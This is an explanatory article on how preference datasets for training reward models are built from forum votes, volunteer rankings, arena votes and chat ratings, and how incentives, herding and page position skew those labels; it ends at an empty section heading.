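# Data quality and contributor incentives in human-feedback datasets gathered from public platforms

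## How a reward model learns from public votes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. Developers use it for qualities such as clarity or tone, which nobody has a formula for. A second model, called the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Many of the judgements come from hired annotators. Others come from the public: forum readers, volunteers, visitors to sites that compare models, and users of chat products. Nobody assigns these contributors their tasks or pays them to be accurate, which affects what a reward model can learn from them.

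*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two steps in RLHF. A developer first trains a reward model on pairwise choices by many people, so that it can rate any piece of text. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. No person needs to look at the responses during this second step, and any quirk the reward model picked up from the votes becomes part of the target.

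Developers collect comparisons because judging answers is easier than writing them. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert notes that people can pick the better of two answers well before they could produce it themselves.

### From votes to scores

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If one writes each strength as an exponential, p = exp(r), and divides through by exp(r_A), the result is

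P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses.

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.00 and response B a score of 0.61. The gap is 1.39, so A's predicted chance of winning a vote against B is 1/(1 + exp(−1.39)), or about 80%. Scores of 102.00 and 100.61 would give the same chance. Because adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a single score has no meaning on its own.

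To build the reward model, a developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into one number. The network scores both members of each pair, and the loss for the pair is

loss = −log P(preferred response beats the other)

The loss for a pair is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher than the other, and large when it scores much lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. Developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

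In the example, a vote for A produces a loss of 0.22 (with natural logarithms) and a vote for B a loss of 1.61. If eight voters in ten choose A, the average loss on this pair is lowest at a gap of 1.39, the logarithm of the four-to-one odds. If only six in ten choose A, the best gap falls to 0.41. In practice a pair often has just one vote, and the network in effect averages over similar pairs.

The formula has no term for who voted or why. A careful reader's vote and a random click carry equal weight, and a vote cast to help a favourite model counts as a judgement of quality. The label also omits how strong the preference was. Anthropic's early annotation interface offered eight degrees of preference, which the developers reduced to a binary label for training. The preferred response may also be wrong, only less so than the other.

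Lambert and colleagues object that reinforcement learning developed around problems with a fixed reward, such as winning a game, whereas human preferences change over time and depend on context. They treat a reward model as a target for optimisation and doubt that it accurately represents what people value.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same kind of loss to the language model itself. DPO replaces the score r with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the current model gives the response, divided by the probability that a frozen starting copy gives it. DPO uses the votes in the same way, so bad labels are a problem for it too.

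### Four public sources, and hired annotators

On forums, readers vote on what other members have written, and researchers infer preferences from the scores. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit communities, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trained reward models on a mix of open datasets in which 93,301 of about 796,000 pairs came from SHP.

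In volunteer annotation projects, people write prompts and answers, and rank one another's work, for an open dataset. The best-known example is OpenAssistant, which released its data in 2023.

In an arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them. The most prominent such site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The French government runs another, compar:IA, which had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026).

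Chat products collect judgements during ordinary use, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by occasionally asking users to choose between two responses, as ChatGPT has done. According to Lambert's chapter on preference data in the same textbook, whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them to compare versions of its model depends on the application.

A developer who hires annotators controls far more of the process than one who relies on public votes. The developer or a data vendor selects and pays the annotators, and the two companies agree on detailed written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. The data arrive in weekly batches, so the buyer can check the work and correct the instructions. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, small for the industry, in which the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later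 ones for poor quality. He also reports that some vendors failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used DPO to train three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on SHP and on HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which annotators with explicit guidelines compared responses from AI assistants. A separate language model judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. Models trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily with more data, while those trained on SHP fell below the untrained baseline in all three model families. Neither restricting the topics nor filtering by score closed the gap.

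This is a poor result for forum votes, though the votes may not be the only cause. SHP's responses are forum comments, and a model that imitates them will not sound like the assistant answers in the test. Banerjee and colleagues list this among the likely explanations, along with the fact that Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness. They tested language models, so their result does not show how well a reward model trained on SHP would score an assistant's answers. Labels from hired annotators are also imperfect. Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate between annotators of only 63% for the helpfulness data in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which crowdworkers labelled.

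### What contributors want and what they control

Many people come to an arena for a free tool. compar:IA, for example, offers 104 models, 29 of them proprietary, without charge or registration. A visitor who wants help with a letter may vote with little thought or not at all. On forums, high scores build a writer's reputation, which encourages writers to post what the community likes.

Other contributors want a particular model or opinion to win. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o users begged OpenAI's chief executive to keep the model available. OpenAI said it had considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing later models. That campaign did not use arena votes, but people with such attachments can also vote in arenas and click rating buttons. Companies that enter their own models in arenas have a commercial interest in the outcome.

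Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* describes Yupp, an arena that combined pay with amusement by rewarding voters with digital scratch cards. Each round of feedback earned a card usually worth up to 250 credits, at 1,000 credits to the dollar and with a cap of $50 a month. The reporter made $6 in about half an hour. She noticed that she earned more when she selected more feedback options, and warned that two equally useful pieces of feedback could earn very different amounts. The scheme encouraged voters to give more feedback but gave them little reason to take more care over it.

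compar:IA has no pay, rankings or badges, and Termignon and colleagues take this as support for reading its data as spontaneous public engagement. Their own account of the site's users complicates that reading. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and Pix, a French platform that certifies digital skills, has built it into a curriculum through which the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. A student who votes because the lesson calls for it is closer to an annotator with a task, except that nobody checks the vote.

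All these motives affect the data by shaping what people submit, what they look at and how they vote. compar:IA leaves all three largely to the visitor. Prompts are free-form, and less than 6% of queries use the site's suggestions. Visitors can also pick the two models, and 19% of the decisive votes in the data behind *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) came from pairs they had picked. After reading the answers, visitors may name a winner, declare a tie or leave. The release that the paper used has 641,277 conversation turns but only about 208,000 human reactions, so most turns carry no judgement. An employer, by contrast, can assign prompts to hired annotators and require an answer on every pair.

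### Why developers use public data anyway

The public casts votes in quantities that would be expensive to commission. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human preference costs about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier Anthropic project. At that price, a dataset the size of SHP would cost around $500,000, but SHP uses votes that Reddit's readers had already cast. Arenas save less money because the operator pays for the models' answers.

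Public prompts also show what people ask when nobody has given them a task. About 89% of the prompts on compar:IA are in French, which made up 0.16% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2 and 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier open dataset. The prompts still come from a particular group of people. Science, technology and education account for 32% of the topics, a share that Termignon and colleagues connect with the platform's use in teaching.

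Low cost is now a weaker reason to collect preferences from the public. Banerjee and colleagues used language models to write conversations and choose the winning responses, which produced synthetic helpfulness preferences for about one cent each. At every budget where they trained on both, the synthetic data did at least as well as any of the human datasets. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. Demand has also shifted. Yupp closed in March 2026 despite having 1.3 million users, and Failory, a start-up newsletter, connects the closure with AI labs' growing reliance on specialists with doctorates. Real prompts, especially in languages and subjects that are underrepresented in other datasets, are now a better reason to turn to the public than cheap labels.

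### How much human preference data is open in 2026

Very little of this data is open together with an account of its origin. Lambert's chapter states that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind its collection. Lambert's lecture is a little milder and speaks of "very few" such models. Both give Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the leading examples. Part of the reason is contractual, since vendors' standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data. Among the open datasets, the largest come from the public:

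| Dataset | Who judged | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reddit voters | 385,000 preferences |
| compar:IA | Arena visitors | 250,000 votes by February 2026 |
| HH | Crowdworkers | 45,000 to 161,000 pairs, depending on the count |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | Hired annotators | 93,000 pairs |
| HelpSteer3 | Annotators with guidelines | 18,000 pairs |

The range for HH reflects a disagreement between papers: Banerjee and colleagues list 45,000 samples, *Pref-CTRL* (2026) 161,000 training examples.

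Some openly published votes are not available for training. compar:IA publishes its data under an open licence, but responses from proprietary models and some open-weight ones can be used only for analysis and evaluation. The compar:IA team surveyed people who had requested the data, and 32% of the 25 respondents named model training as a use. It is harder to establish what the large companies do. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest ones is unknown.

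## How votes and posts become preference pairs

Few public platforms record their users' judgements as preference pairs. A forum reader can upvote one comment without having to compare it with another, and a volunteer may rank several replies. An arena vote compares two responses, but the voter can also declare a tie. Developers therefore need a rule for converting these records into pairs, and every such rule discards some of the information contributors provided.

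### Forum scores

Anthropic researchers described an early rule of this kind for forums. Careful human comparisons were expensive, and the team hoped that a reward model would need fewer of them if it had first trained on millions of pairs from public websites. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, took most of their pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Readers there vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. The researchers scored each answer as follows:

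score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count scored −1. For each question, the researchers drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions where they could not find two different scores.

An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, because the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3 and acceptance adds 1. An unaccepted answer with 12 upvotes also scores 4, because the logarithm of 13 is 3.7, which rounds up. The two answers tie, so they can't form a pair. The same is true for any unaccepted answer with 11 to 21 upvotes. An unaccepted answer would need at least 22 upvotes to beat the accepted one, and would lose with 10 or fewer.

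Rounding removes many close calls, which is useful when a difference of one or two votes means little, but an answer with 11 upvotes still beats one with 10. The formula also weights the asker's acceptance oddly against other readers' votes. Acceptance adds one point, which is equivalent to doubling 1 + upvotes. Before rounding, it is therefore worth one upvote on an answer that has none, and 101 upvotes on an answer that has 100.

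For Reddit, Askell and colleagues used a simpler rule. They took two comment threads under the same post that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They used only communities they thought had good discussions, and excluded deleted comments and those by bots. Neither this rule nor the Stack Exchange one adjusts for how long an answer or comment had been online. The researchers had 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. They added 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, labelling the restored text as better.

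The team first trained models on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on smaller datasets such as human comparisons of summaries. When fine-tuning used only 500 pairs, the first stage clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones.

Training on forum pairs before fine-tuning worked best when the researchers made the forum labels cruder. They replaced each pair in which A beat B with two new ones: A tagged "good" beats A tagged "bad", and B tagged "bad" beats B tagged "good". The model then learned only whether each text was good or bad, without comparing A with B. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, it was on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than a model that had started from the original forum pairs. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model that has learned a forum's ranking has to unlearn part of it when the next task ranks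 things differently. Their result supports training on forum votes before training on better labels, but gives some reason to distrust how the votes rank one post against another.

### Stanford's rule about time

A comment posted early has longer to collect votes, so a higher score may only mean that more people saw it. To account for this, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) counts a comment as preferred only if it is newer than the other comment in the pair and still has the higher score, according to Stanford's dataset card.

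Suppose one reader comments at 9:00 and another at 13:00. If the morning comment ends with a score of 25 and the afternoon comment with 40, the pair goes into the dataset with the afternoon comment as the winner, because it scored higher despite being posted four hours later. If the scores are reversed, the morning comment may have scored higher because it was posted earlier, so the researchers discard the pair, even if the morning comment was better.

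One line of the card states the time condition backwards. The preferred comment is the later one, according to the card's introduction, the field that records the time difference, and *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023).

Under this rule, the first comment on a post can appear in the data only as the rejected response, and the last only as the preferred one. Even an excellent first answer that nobody improves on is never a preferred response. Late comments may also differ from early ones in ways that have little to do with helpfulness. Their writers can correct or refer to earlier comments, and a reward model could learn to favour these signs of a late reply.

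The rule does not fully remove the effect of exposure either. A later comment can still have had more readers if the post attracted most of its readers in the evening or Reddit showed that comment nearer the top. Reddit also displays the scores, and Stanford cites an earlier finding that a high score makes further upvotes more likely. This herding favours a later comment once it has moved ahead. Stanford cautions that the labels might have been different if readers had voted without seeing the scores.

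To be included, each comment also needs a score of at least 2 and its post a score of at least 10, where a score is one plus upvotes minus downvotes. The researchers excluded edited posts and comments by moderators or the original poster. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each community and searched for similar ones, so the questions had already proved popular. Three communities, on engineering, cooking and baking, supply 42% of the pairs.

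These conditions still admit pairs in which a comment with a score of 3 beat one with a score of 2. Stanford suggests keeping only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs from any post. On the cooking data, a model trained on this smaller set predicted the winner more accurately in test pairs with closer scores than a model trained on all the pairs.

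Stanford's card reports 72–73% accuracy for a reward model trained on all 18 communities, ranging from 65% to 80% across communities, and warns that a model trained on one subject will do badly on an unrelated one. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google reached 83.2% with a version of the company's PaLM 2 model. These figures measure how often a reward model picks the comment that the timestamp rule labelled as the winner, so high accuracy is compatible with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that training on SHP made language models' answers worse.

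### Using the number of votes

Under a post about halving the sugar in a cheesecake, SHP contains a comment with 101 votes that explains how sugar balances the rich ingredients. Three others, mostly about how much sugar the writers leave out themselves, have 15, 14 and 9 votes. A binary label treats the 101-to-9 win and the 15-to-14 win alike. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use this example to argue for a graded label. Their method, vote-based preference optimisation (VPO), sets a target for the chance that the first response beats the second:

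target = (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c)

Here v1 and v2 are the votes for the two responses, and c is a positive number that the developer chooses. It works like adding c imaginary votes to each side, which keeps the target near one half when there are few real votes. With c = 1, a vote count of 1 to 0 gives a target of 0.67, while 100 to 0 gives 0.99.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Cho and colleagues start from a symmetrical prior belief about the share of people who would choose the first response, a Beta(c, c) distribution. They then treat the votes as independent choices between the two responses and take the average of the updated belief. The loss for the pair becomes a weighted sum:

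loss = −target × log P(first beats second) − (1 − target) × log P(second beats first)

With a binary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so a single pair pushes the scores apart without limit. With a graded label the loss is lowest at a definite gap, which follows from the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Votes | Binary label | VPO target (c = 1) | Score gap with the lowest loss |
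|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 14 to 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 to 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Cho and colleagues tested the idea on language models by adding it to DPO. An automatic judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. On questions from SHP, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model won 42.1% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 51.8% with vote counts. The smaller Pythia model gained half a percentage point, well within the reported error of about two points. When the judge corrected for answer length, the Llama model won 28.0% after ordinary DPO and 41.4% with vote counts. The graded labels therefore undid part of the harm from the forum pairs, at least for Llama, but the model still did worse than before preference training.

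One reason may be that Reddit votes do not fit the statistical assumption. Readers vote on each comment separately. They can upvote both, or see only one, and the score they see may influence their vote. A score of 101 to 9 is therefore weaker evidence than if 110 people had each chosen between the two comments.

For datasets without vote counts, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* proposes a related approach. A small model trained on some human labels judges the remaining pairs, and each pair counts for more in training the further apart the small model rates its two responses.

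### Volunteers who wrote, rated and ranked the messages

OpenAssistant collected its data on a website of its own, so its organisers could decide what to ask people. As Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe it, volunteers played both sides of a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The same pool of people judged the results. The work had five stages:

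1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. A lottery decided which prompts went forward, because writing prompts was especially popular.
2. Other volunteers labelled the prompt for spam, breaches of the guidelines and quality.
3. Volunteers added replies, either as the assistant or as the user continuing the conversation.
4. Others labelled those replies in the same way.
5. Volunteers who saw two or more assistant replies to the same message ranked them from best to worst.

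Under the settings published with the dataset, each prompt and reply needed three reviews, and each set of competing replies needed three rankings. The team combined the rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two of them prefer A to B. The method accepts these majorities in order of strength and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. The result is A, B, C, which gives three preference pairs. A's two-to-one win over B gets the same label as its unanimous win over C, so, like the binary forum labels, these labels don't record the degree of agreement.

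The site gave contributors points instead of money for each task, with more for writing an assistant's reply than for writing a prompt. Many of the points came later and depended on other users. A reply gained points if others ranked it highly and lost them if others marked it as spam or voted it down. Contributors could follow their position on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

This gave writers a reason to produce replies that other volunteers would like. Kilcher and colleagues describe no comparable reward for ranking carefully. A progress bar under the text box also encouraged writers to produce longer replies, although the guidelines told rankers not to judge by length. Some users pasted in text from ChatGPT. The team banned those it caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but warned that some generated text probably remained. Moderators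 also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users whose contributions received the most negative labels, reports and downvotes.

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. They produced most of the dataset's 161,443 messages, in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Because they could choose their tasks, the dataset is unbalanced. Of its 66,497 conversations, 52,159 consist of a single prompt not yet drawn in the lottery, and only 10,968 are complete.

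Contributions also varied widely around the average. A small number of very active users produced a significant share of the data, although Kilcher and colleagues give no percentage. They expect these users' values and interests to be overrepresented. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey on the project's Discord server, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. They were about 2% of the volunteers and probably among the more engaged, so the figures are only a rough guide to the rest. Most of the messages are in English or Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community.

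The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting model scored higher on a chat benchmark than a Llama model trained only to imitate good replies (1,068 points against 979), but lower on a programming test (0.15 against 0.20). OpenAI had reported more consistent gains for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from what people ranked. OpenAI's annotators compared answers written by the model the company was training, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers compared answers written by people, so the reward model learned from human text but had to score machine text. A reward model trained on forum comments has the same mismatch.

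### From an arena vote to a dataset

Arenas avoid this mismatch because the responses come from AI models. On Arena, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), visitors can continue the conversation with both anonymous models before they vote, and can click "tie" or "both are bad" instead of naming a winner. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The operators filter out conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer, since these could reveal which model wrote which answer. They also flag unsafe requests, about 3% of the total, and have tested a way to detect abnormal voting. Visitors agree to the public release of their data when they accept the terms of use. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and the team announced a public dataset of more than 100,000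 votes. By the same paper's count, only 143 people had contributed to Anthropic's HH dataset, which has more conversations. An arena therefore draws on far more people but provides much less evidence of how reliable each of them is.

A win converts directly into a preference pair. A tie does not, because the standard Bradley-Terry loss does not account for ties. A developer can drop ties or give them a target of one half, as VPO would for an equal vote. With the one-half target, two excellent answers get the same label as two useless ones, even though the visitor had separate buttons for the two cases. After a long conversation, the developer also can't tell from the vote which turn decided it.

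The leaderboard estimates one score for each AI model from about 8,000 votes on average, so random errors largely cancel out. A reward model trained on the same votes has to score individual responses, and each arena prompt and its pair of answers usually gets only one vote. Noise that hardly changes a ranking may still make a reward model score a particular kind of answer inaccurately.

Arena pairs models of similar strength more often than random selection would, because those comparisons help most in determining the ranking. When calculating the leaderboard, Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to pairings that the site shows often. A reward model trained on the raw votes lacks this correction, and many of those votes will compare answers of nearly equal quality.

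### Arena's own reward model

Arena now trains a reward model on its votes. The model stands in for voters when a new AI model has too few human votes to rank. Arena calls the system AutoEval and describes four steps:

1. It samples real prompts, with their pairs of responses, from recent votes on the site.
2. It replaces one response in each pair with the new model's answer to the same prompt.
3. The reward model scores both responses, and the system converts the difference into a probability, which counts as a partial vote.
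4. It combines these partial votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the new model's place on the leaderboard.

A model with an 80% chance of winning would receive 0.8 of a vote, and the other model would receive 0.2. The site labels the resulting score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena trained the text version on millions of comparisons. According to the company, it predicts human votes 8–10% more accurately than leading language models acting as judges. To test the whole system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when their true scores differed by more than 10 points, and every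 time when they differed by more than 15.

The company reported all these figures itself. The time split makes the test more convincing than one on older models, since the reward model could not have learned from votes on the new ones. But the correlation of 0.98 is with the leaderboard, where errors on single votes can average out over thousands of comparisons, so the reward model may be much less accurate on individual answers. The leaderboard also reflects the preferences of Arena's own voters. If they favour confident or attractively formatted answers, a reward model that has learned the same preference will score well on this test.

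Arena acknowledges that users' preferences drift over time, that a tie can mean two strong or two weak answers, and that treating every comparison as a simple win or loss discards information. In its post, Arena says that ties need explicit modelling but gives no formula.

### Ratings of a single response

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products produce no pair because the user sees and rates only one response. Developers cannot easily match a liked response with a disliked one from another user, since users rarely send the same prompt in the same context. Instead, they often train a classifier to predict the rating itself. Sidahmed and colleagues distinguish such classifiers, whose scores should be close to 0 or 1, from reward models that only have to score the better of two responses higher.

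Comparisons and single ratings pass different biases to the model. When one person compares two answers to the same prompt, that person's general strictness affects both answers and largely cancels out, which cannot happen with a single rating. An easy question may also collect more thumbs-up than a hard one regardless of how good the answers are, and a satisfied user may leave without clicking. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser plugin for donating chatbot conversations to research, in which ratings are also optional. OpenAI used ratings of this kind as a reward signal in a 2025 GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew.

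### What developers use now

Most of the datasets described here date from 2021 to 2023, and newer reward models often use much larger collections, but forum votes are still used for a first stage of training. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes WorldPM, a reward model from Alibaba's Qwen group that first trained on 15 million pairs from public forums, about twice as many as Askell and colleagues took from theirs. The group then fine-tuned it on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. Stanford NLP has also released *SHP-2*, a successor to SHP that has between 1 and 10 million examples and adds Stack Exchange to Reddit.

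Other developers combine human and machine judgement. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) were trained on 26 million pairs that people and AI systems curated together. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists human rankings, language-model judgements and checks against known correct answers as ordinary sources of labels. Older data remain common in research. Experiments from 2026 use HH and the TL;DR summaries, and one of these studies judged its results with a reward model that OpenAssistant released in 2023.

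Public votes are also used to test reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) evaluates its reward models on several benchmarks, including LitBench and a set of writing comparisons from Arena. LitBench's labels come from upvote counts on social media replies, while a single visitor's vote determines the correct answer for each Arena comparison.

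## Which submissions get seen and voted on

A vote count depends on how many people saw a submission as well as on how much they liked it. If readers judge an answer independently, then

expected upvotes = readers who see the answer × share of those readers who upvote it

An answer that 1,000 people see and 3% upvote gets about 30 votes, while one that 200 people see and 10% upvote gets about 20. A rule that labels the answer with more votes as better therefore picks the one that readers were less likely to upvote.

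Stanford's timestamp rule corrects only for the head start of early comments. Experiments show that page position and displayed scores also affect vote counts. These experiments measured votes, views and downloads, and none involved training a reward model.

### What one early upvote does

Good comments tend to get upvotes both early and late, so ordinary voting records cannot show whether early votes cause later ones. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 newly posted comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither.

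In an experiment, the next person to see a comment that had been given an upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment left alone, according to MIT News, and the upvoted comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting an unfair score.

Upvotes led to herding under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under stories about IT, economics or general news. The 25% figure may therefore be too high for a programming forum.

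Even so, an increase of that size would change many forum labels. In the formula Askell and colleagues used for Stack Exchange, 25% more votes adds about 0.32 to an answer's score before rounding, which raises the rounded score by a whole point in roughly one case in three. Keeping only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score, as Stanford suggests, is much safer, although some comments will have gained far more than the average.

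The artificial upvotes also drew more people to vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains how the team separated changes in who voted from changes in what voters thought. They followed the same users over time and found little sign that upvotes attracted more generous voters. The share of upvotes rose within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. This makes the data harder to repair later, because dividing votes by views could correct for extra exposure but not for changed opinions.

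### The music market

One early vote can also decide which of several similar items becomes popular. To measure how much of an item's success comes from such accidents, researchers have to run the same history several times. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with 48 songs by unknown bands and 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download any song.

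One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used a song's popularity in this group to measure its quality. They divided the other participants among eight separate "worlds", where people could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. In one version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another, in a column with the most downloaded at the top.

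| Layout | Inequality, counts hidden | Inequality, counts shown | Difference between worlds, counts hidden | Difference between worlds, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Column sorted by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

These figures come from a reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. The difference between worlds is the average gap, in percentage points, between a song's share of downloads in one world and in another. An average song's share was only 2.1%, so a gap of 1.3 points is large. (For the hidden counts, the researchers compared random halves of the same group.)

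The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs of middling quality could rank almost anywhere. Sorting the songs by popularity made the results more unequal and less predictable. Forums commonly sort answers the same way.

Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they liked them. In their model, a listener chooses a song with a probability proportional to

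position effect × (α × appeal of the title + downloads so far)

and then downloads it with a fixed probability, which is the song's quality. The constant α sets how many downloads it takes to outweigh the appeal of a title. Simulations of this model came close to the inequality and unpredictability in the real experiment. The other evidence for the claim is weaker. Krumme and colleagues found almost no correlation between how often people tried a song and how often they then downloaded it, but they measured this among participants who saw no counts.

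Muchnik and colleagues did find a change of opinion, so the music result may not apply to votes. Listeners keep the songs they download, whereas an upvote takes little effort and may partly express agreement with the crowd.

More traffic does little to correct early accidents. The experiment had about 2,500 listens per world in the sorted layout. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation to 100,000 listens, the difference between worlds fell only from about 1.2 points to 0.8, and inequality rose to 0.69. Without visible counts, the difference almost vanished.

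### Position on the page

Stack Exchange accidentally provided a test of how an answer's position affects voting. Until August 2009 it listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and afterwards in random order. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) compared about 200,000 votes on the programming site Stack Overflow from before the change with 2.8 million from after it. They used pairs of answers with the same score, so neither had a visible lead.

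The older of the two answers was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, its chance was about 45% when it was always first and 35% in random order. Since random order puts it first half the time, its chance when listed second must have been about 25%, so moving up one place could almost double an answer's chance. The effect of position grows with the number of answers on the page. An earlier study of the same change in ordering found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled short and long pages.

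Burghardt and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the best of two or eight real answers to questions about English. Some workers saw random scores beside the answers, with the highest score at the top. When shown eight answers, these workers chose from the top half of the list 68% of the time. With only two answers and no scores, workers slightly favoured the lower one, so readers do not always prefer the first answer.

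Once the researchers controlled for position, the fake scores had no measurable effect. This seems to conflict with the experiment on early upvotes, but Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of score and position were hard to separate because the scores also determined the order of the list.

On real Stack Exchange pages with two answers, votes split between the upper and lower answers in almost the same proportions as in the experiment with fake scores. If the better answer usually came first on the real pages, one would expect its lead to be larger than in the experiment. On pages with eight answers, real voters favoured the top answer more strongly than the paid workers had, so quality could have had more influence there.

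Newer evidence also indicates that votes create exposure. In a 2022 experiment on Stack Overflow, reported in *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions. The analysis covers 22,856 questions. After four weeks, upvoted questions averaged about 88 views, against 75 for the others. Among questions with no answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. A second upvote had no detectable further effect.

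Wachs and colleagues did not test whether upvotes on an answer attract more upvotes, so their study does not replicate the 2013 experiment. They also lost about a third of their planned sample, mainly because users deleted questions, and lost more from the untreated group. But their result implies an effect on reward model data before anyone votes on an answer. A question needs at least two answers to form a preference pair, and the untreated questions averaged only 0.95, so luck with an early vote affects which questions can enter a dataset.

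Simulated readers cannot yet replace such experiments. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested whether a language model playing a series of forum readers would reproduce the first-upvote effect. The model could output the prediction that an early upvote should attract more, but its simulated readers upvoted the comment every time, whatever the comment's initial score.

### Why too few people read new posts

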